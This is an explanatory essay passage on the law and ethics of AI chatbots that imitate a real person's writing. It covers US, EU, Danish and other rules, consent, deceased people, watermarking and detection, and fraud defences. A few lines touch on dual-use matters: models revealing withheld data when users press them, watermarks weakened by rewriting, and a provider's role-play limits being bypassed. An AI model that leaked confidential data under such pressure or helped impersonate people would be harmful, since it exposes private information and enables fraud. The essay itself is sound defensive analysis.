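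If Callum used the chatbot to ask Bridget's colleague for £20, he would commit fraud under English law even if the colleague never paid. California also makes it a crime to credibly impersonate a real person online in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. The law does not require imitation of a face or voice, so it could cover a text-only copy, but it would probably not cover a clearly labelled chatbot.

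Bridget is therefore least protected if Callum keeps the chatbot to himself, which may be the version she minds most.

### The NO FAKES Act and state laws

The main federal proposal in the United States is the NO FAKES Act, which has not become law. Senators introduced the current version on 20 May 2026. On 18 June, Senator Blackburn's office announced that the Judiciary Committee had approved it unanimously (*Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). On 21 November, the head of Creative Artists Agency, a large talent agency, was still urging Congress to pass it (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*).

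The committee's text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone the right to authorise digital replicas of themselves. It defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation of someone's voice or visual likeness in a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission. Because the definition lists recordings and images, "voice" is unlikely to include a writer's style, and Callum's chatbot would almost certainly fall outside the bill.

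The bill would prohibit making a replica it covers available to the public without authorisation, and offering a product designed mainly to produce unauthorised replicas of particular people. It would not prohibit general-purpose tools. Websites that host other people's uploads would be liable only after receiving a valid notice or court order, or if they deliberately avoided receiving one. The bill excludes news, biography, criticism, satire and parody, unless the replica shows sexually explicit conduct.

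After a notice, the bill also relies on digital fingerprints, identifiers that let a site recognise further copies of the same file. These help against a faked song that people keep uploading, but they would do little against a talking avatar, because it generates new speech in every conversation.

In *Tell Congress* (2026), Trendacosta objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the NO FAKES Act would add a layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms. A site that faces liability for leaving material up does have a reason to also remove lawful parody. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, a summary from Senator Blackburn's office, says that the sponsors added a procedure for contesting removals and that the bill would override future state laws on digital replicas.

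Several US states already restrict unauthorised imitation of a person's voice or likeness. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects voices as well as names and likenesses, but it defines a voice as a sound and so doesn't cover written style. California protects dead people against unauthorised replicas in films and recordings, but only if their identity had commercial value. California also refuses to enforce certain vague contract terms that would let a replica do work the person would otherwise have done. None of these laws was written for chatbots that imitate an ordinary person's text messages.

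### Denmark's bill and the EU's disclosure rules

Denmark proposes to add protection against imitation to its Copyright Act. The draft would forbid publishing realistic digital imitations of someone's physical characteristics, such as appearance or voice, without consent, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (*Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes*, 2026). A separate provision would protect artists' performances. The draft exempts satire, parody and social criticism, unless they are misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests.

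The Danish government introduced its bill on 8 October 2026, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Some accounts describe it as an existing law because earlier drafts gave starting dates of 31 March and then 1 July 2026, but both dates passed without a law. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

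Lawyers disagree about using copyright law for this purpose. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) notes that European law has traditionally treated voice and image as personality rights, which people use mainly for defence and cannot transfer. In *Copyright or personality rights?*, Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026) call the Danish approach fundamentally flawed in both its concepts and its aims. One practical attraction is that the draft would give people a legal basis for using existing EU procedures to have platforms remove imitations, as the European Parliament's research service explains (EPRS, 2026). But the Danish bill wouldn't help Bridget either, because her spelling is not a physical characteristic.

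The EU's AI Act deals with disclosure rather than permission. As adopted in 2024, it applies the following duties from 2 August 2026:

- Providers must design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.
- Providers of generative systems must mark their output, including text, in a form that software can detect.
- Organisations and professionals who publish deepfakes must disclose them, but the Act's definition of a deepfake covers only images, audio and video.
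- They must also disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

A chatbot could meet the first duty with a notice that it is an AI, without saying whether Bridget had agreed to it. Callum would not have to disclose anything if his use was personal.

Other countries' rules have similar gaps. The IP Helpdesk describes a French offence of distributing generated visual or audio content that represents a person's image or words without their consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or labelled as such. China's rules come closer to covering text. They require labels on dialogue and writing services that simulate a human and could mislead the public, but they don't require the imitated person's permission.

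### Should the law protect a style?

In its July 2024 report on digital replicas, the US Copyright Office recommended a federal law against unauthorised replicas of anyone, but advised against including artistic style for the time being.

Artists had told the US Copyright Office that a model can produce work in their manner within seconds and flood the market with substitutes. The Office took the concern seriously but answered that copyright has never covered style as such, that there are good policy reasons not to create property rights in it, and that other remedies exist. An artist can sue if the output is too close to a particular work, or if a seller falsely suggests that the artist endorsed it. In its later pre-publication report of May 2025 on AI training, the Office accepted that imitating a style can harm an author's market even when no single output infringes. It treated this harm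 as relevant to whether training on the author's books is fair use, but that does not give the author a right to the style.

The case for protection has become stronger since 2024. Readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues preferred imitations of well-known authors by fine-tuned models to imitations by trained writers, so models can produce good substitutes for an author's work. But human writers also learn by imitation, and a court would need a way to decide when two styles are too alike. Style embeddings cannot provide a fair legal test, because they make mistakes and someone would have to choose the similarity threshold.

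A right to style would also be a poor fit for Bridget's case, because thousands of people drop their apostrophes and she has no market to lose. Her complaint is that Callum attributes invented statements to her. A rule against presenting generated text as an identifiable person's words without their consent would address that complaint in any medium and leave novelists free to write like one another. It would need its own exceptions for satire and fiction.

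### What the target person agrees to

A person who consents to being copied has to decide which material goes into the copy, what it may do, who may talk to it, and for how long. Jeremy Allaire had used his agent for drafting, and he himself decided to let employees talk to it. If a company had built the agent for him, his consent to its use for drafting would not have covered those conversations.

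The U.S. Senate bill requires a written licence with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and limits it to ten years during the person's life. A child's licence needs court approval, lasts at most five years and ends when the child turns 18. Union agreements that address replicas can set other terms. The right can't be sold while the person is alive, and creditors can't take it in bankruptcy. These rules are sensible for chatbots too, although the bill doesn't cover text.

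Under the GDPR, consent must be specific, informed and freely given. Consent may not be freely given when an employer asks staff to supply their emails for digital twins, because employees may be afraid to refuse.

Under the GDPR, people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful, but the builder must stop and, without another legal basis, erase the data. The European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. A LoRA adapter trained to write like one person would be hard to call anonymous, so the builder should expect to delete it along with the messages used to train it.

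The American bill is less generous, because it lets a replica already in a recording or film stay in use on the licence's terms after the licence expires. This makes sense for a finished film, which would be hard to finance if an actor could withdraw from it years later. A copy that keeps answering new questions is different, because each answer can attribute something new to the person. A contract for such a copy should therefore specify what happens to the stored messages, the adapter and any saved conversations when the contract ends.

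### Who decides for the dead

The U.S. Senate bill would pass the right to a person's heirs, or to whomever the person chose in a will. The right would last for ten years after death, and the holder could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after death, by showing authorised public use of the voice or likeness in the previous two years. An ordinary family usually could not meet this condition, but a singer's estate could do so easily because songs still on sale would count as such use.

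Jennifer Ann Crecente died in 2006, so her family could register a right only by showing such use in the two years before the bill became law. Even then, the chatbot with her name might not have counted as a replica, because it used an existing yearbook photograph rather than a newly generated likeness.

Protection under the Danish draft would last for 50 years after death, according to EPRS. The GDPR does not protect the dead but allows member states to do so, and Denmark already applies its data protection rules for ten years after death. Copyright in letters and messages generally lasts for 70 years after the writer's death, so heirs may control these texts long after most other protection has ended.

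Giving heirs control assumes that they know and respect what the dead person wanted. The mourners Li and Lan interviewed left out shameful or stubborn traits, and siblings might disagree about whether to make a copy. Instructions written before death would settle more than any inheritance rule. They could specify whether the person wants a copy, which messages it may use, who may talk to it and when it should end. Few people have written such instructions. Without them, the safest course is probably to keep any copy private, since the dead person can no longer correct what it tells strangers.

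### Messages from other people

A person's archive also contains what others wrote to them. In the Personal Imitation Game, those people had not explicitly agreed to the use of their messages. Bridget can consent to the use of her own messages, but her sister wrote half of their conversation, and the two discuss their mother's hospital scan. Health information has extra protection under the GDPR. Their mother has an interest in the archive even if she never sent a message in it.

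If Bridget builds a copy for herself at home, the household exemption probably applies. A company that offers her the service cannot rely on the exemption. A copy that talks to the public could also reveal the scan to anyone who asks about Friday.

Builders can reduce the problem, but usually at some cost to the copy:

- They can use only the target's own messages. This is enough to compute a style vector, but a model trained this way doesn't learn how the person responds to others.
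- They can replace the other side of each conversation with a short neutral summary, which preserves some context and removes the partners' wording.
- They can remove names and health details before training. Software will miss some, and family members may still recognise the events.
- They can ask the people who appear most often. In most archives a few people probably account for much of the material, so asking ten of them might cover most of what the copy needs.

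Leaving out anyone who refuses is better than treating silence as consent, but it would also change the copy. For example, a copy of Bridget made without the messages to her sister might never send a kiss.

### Providers' rules and labels

Companies that offer models set their own limits. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic, and list photorealistic images and voices as examples. The wording could also cover imitation in text, though this is disputable. Such rules apply immediately and in every country, and they don't require a victim to hire a lawyer.

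Enforcement is less reliable, as Muse's role play of Vanniall showed. With private individuals, the provider also can't tell whose messages a user has pasted in. A request to "reply in the style of these texts" looks the same whether the texts are the user's own or a former girlfriend's. The provider could ask for proof, such as a confirmation sent to the target's phone, but that would also burden the many people who only want help with their own email.

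Callum could also avoid the provider by running an open model on his own computer, where no company reviews what he does. The best copies in *IMPersona* ran on one such model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough for a home computer.

Honest users can learn from a label that they are dealing with software. To prevent misattributed views as well, the label would have to state whether the person being imitated agreed to it and whether that person checks the answers. For example, the label "Jeremy Allaire has not seen this reply" would be more useful to his employees than "AI-generated".

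### Marking and detecting generated text

Labels disappear when someone copies the text into another app. A watermark is meant to survive this, because it is in the choice of words. In one widely studied design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into a green half and a red half at every step, and the program nudges the model towards green. Human writing should be green about half the time. For a text of T tokens, of which g are green, a detector computes

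z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

Suppose the nudge makes 80% of the tokens green. A 200-token email then has 160 green tokens and a z of 8.5, which would practically never happen by chance. A 15-token text message has 12 green tokens and a z of 2.3. About 18 in every 1,000 human messages of that length would have at least as many green tokens by chance, so a detector strict enough not to flag them would miss much of what the model wrote. Watermarks therefore work worst on the short private messages that an imitator of Bridget would send. Rewriting the text also weakens a watermark, and anyone running an open model can leave it out.

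Detectors that look for general signs of machine writing don't need anything built into the model. But they can miss better imitations. Pangram, one such detector, missed nearly all the literary texts generated by fine-tuned models.

A company could instead compare a suspicious email with the supposed sender's earlier writing. This is more promising, at least for long emails, because verifiers reject most prompted imitations. But a real employee who writes in a hurry or lets an assistant polish a draft could fail the check. The company would also have to keep a sample of everyone's writing, which a thief could use to train an imitation.

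### Protecting the archive

Anyone who builds a copy of themselves gathers scattered messages in one place, where a single theft exposes them all. The owner can keep the archive encrypted on their own computer and train the model there, as *Panza* does, and limit which memories the copy may retrieve for each listener. For example, Bridget's copy doesn't need access to her family messages when it talks to her manager. The search program should enforce this limit by withholding those messages from the model, because a model that has received them may reveal them when a user presses it, even if it was told to keep them secret.

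Access control protects facts better than it protects style. Most of DITTO's gain came from the first three texts, and almost everyone who knows Bridget has at least three of hers. Her sister's phone also holds their whole conversation, no matter how well Bridget protects her own phone.

### Checking through a second channel

The most dependable defence against a fraudulent message is to contact the supposed sender another way. If a text from a new number claiming to be from Bridget asks for £20, the colleague can call Bridget on the number she already has for her. This works however good the imitation is, because it doesn't depend on judging the writing. The colleague should use contact details from before the message, since a fraudster can supply a number too. The check fails if the fraudster controls Bridget's real phone.

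Voice cloning has made phone calls, particularly incoming ones, weaker proof of who is speaking. In December 2024 the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word or phrase to verify one another. Agreeing on it in person is safer, because anyone who steals their message archive can read a phrase they sent by text. For the same reason, a question about a shared holiday is a weak test if the two people texted about it.

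The main weakness is that people have to remember to check. A workplace can require a call-back for every payment above a certain amount and any change of bank details, even when the request plainly comes from the boss, so that checking doesn't depend on someone becoming suspicious. Friends are unlikely to call back about a request for £20.
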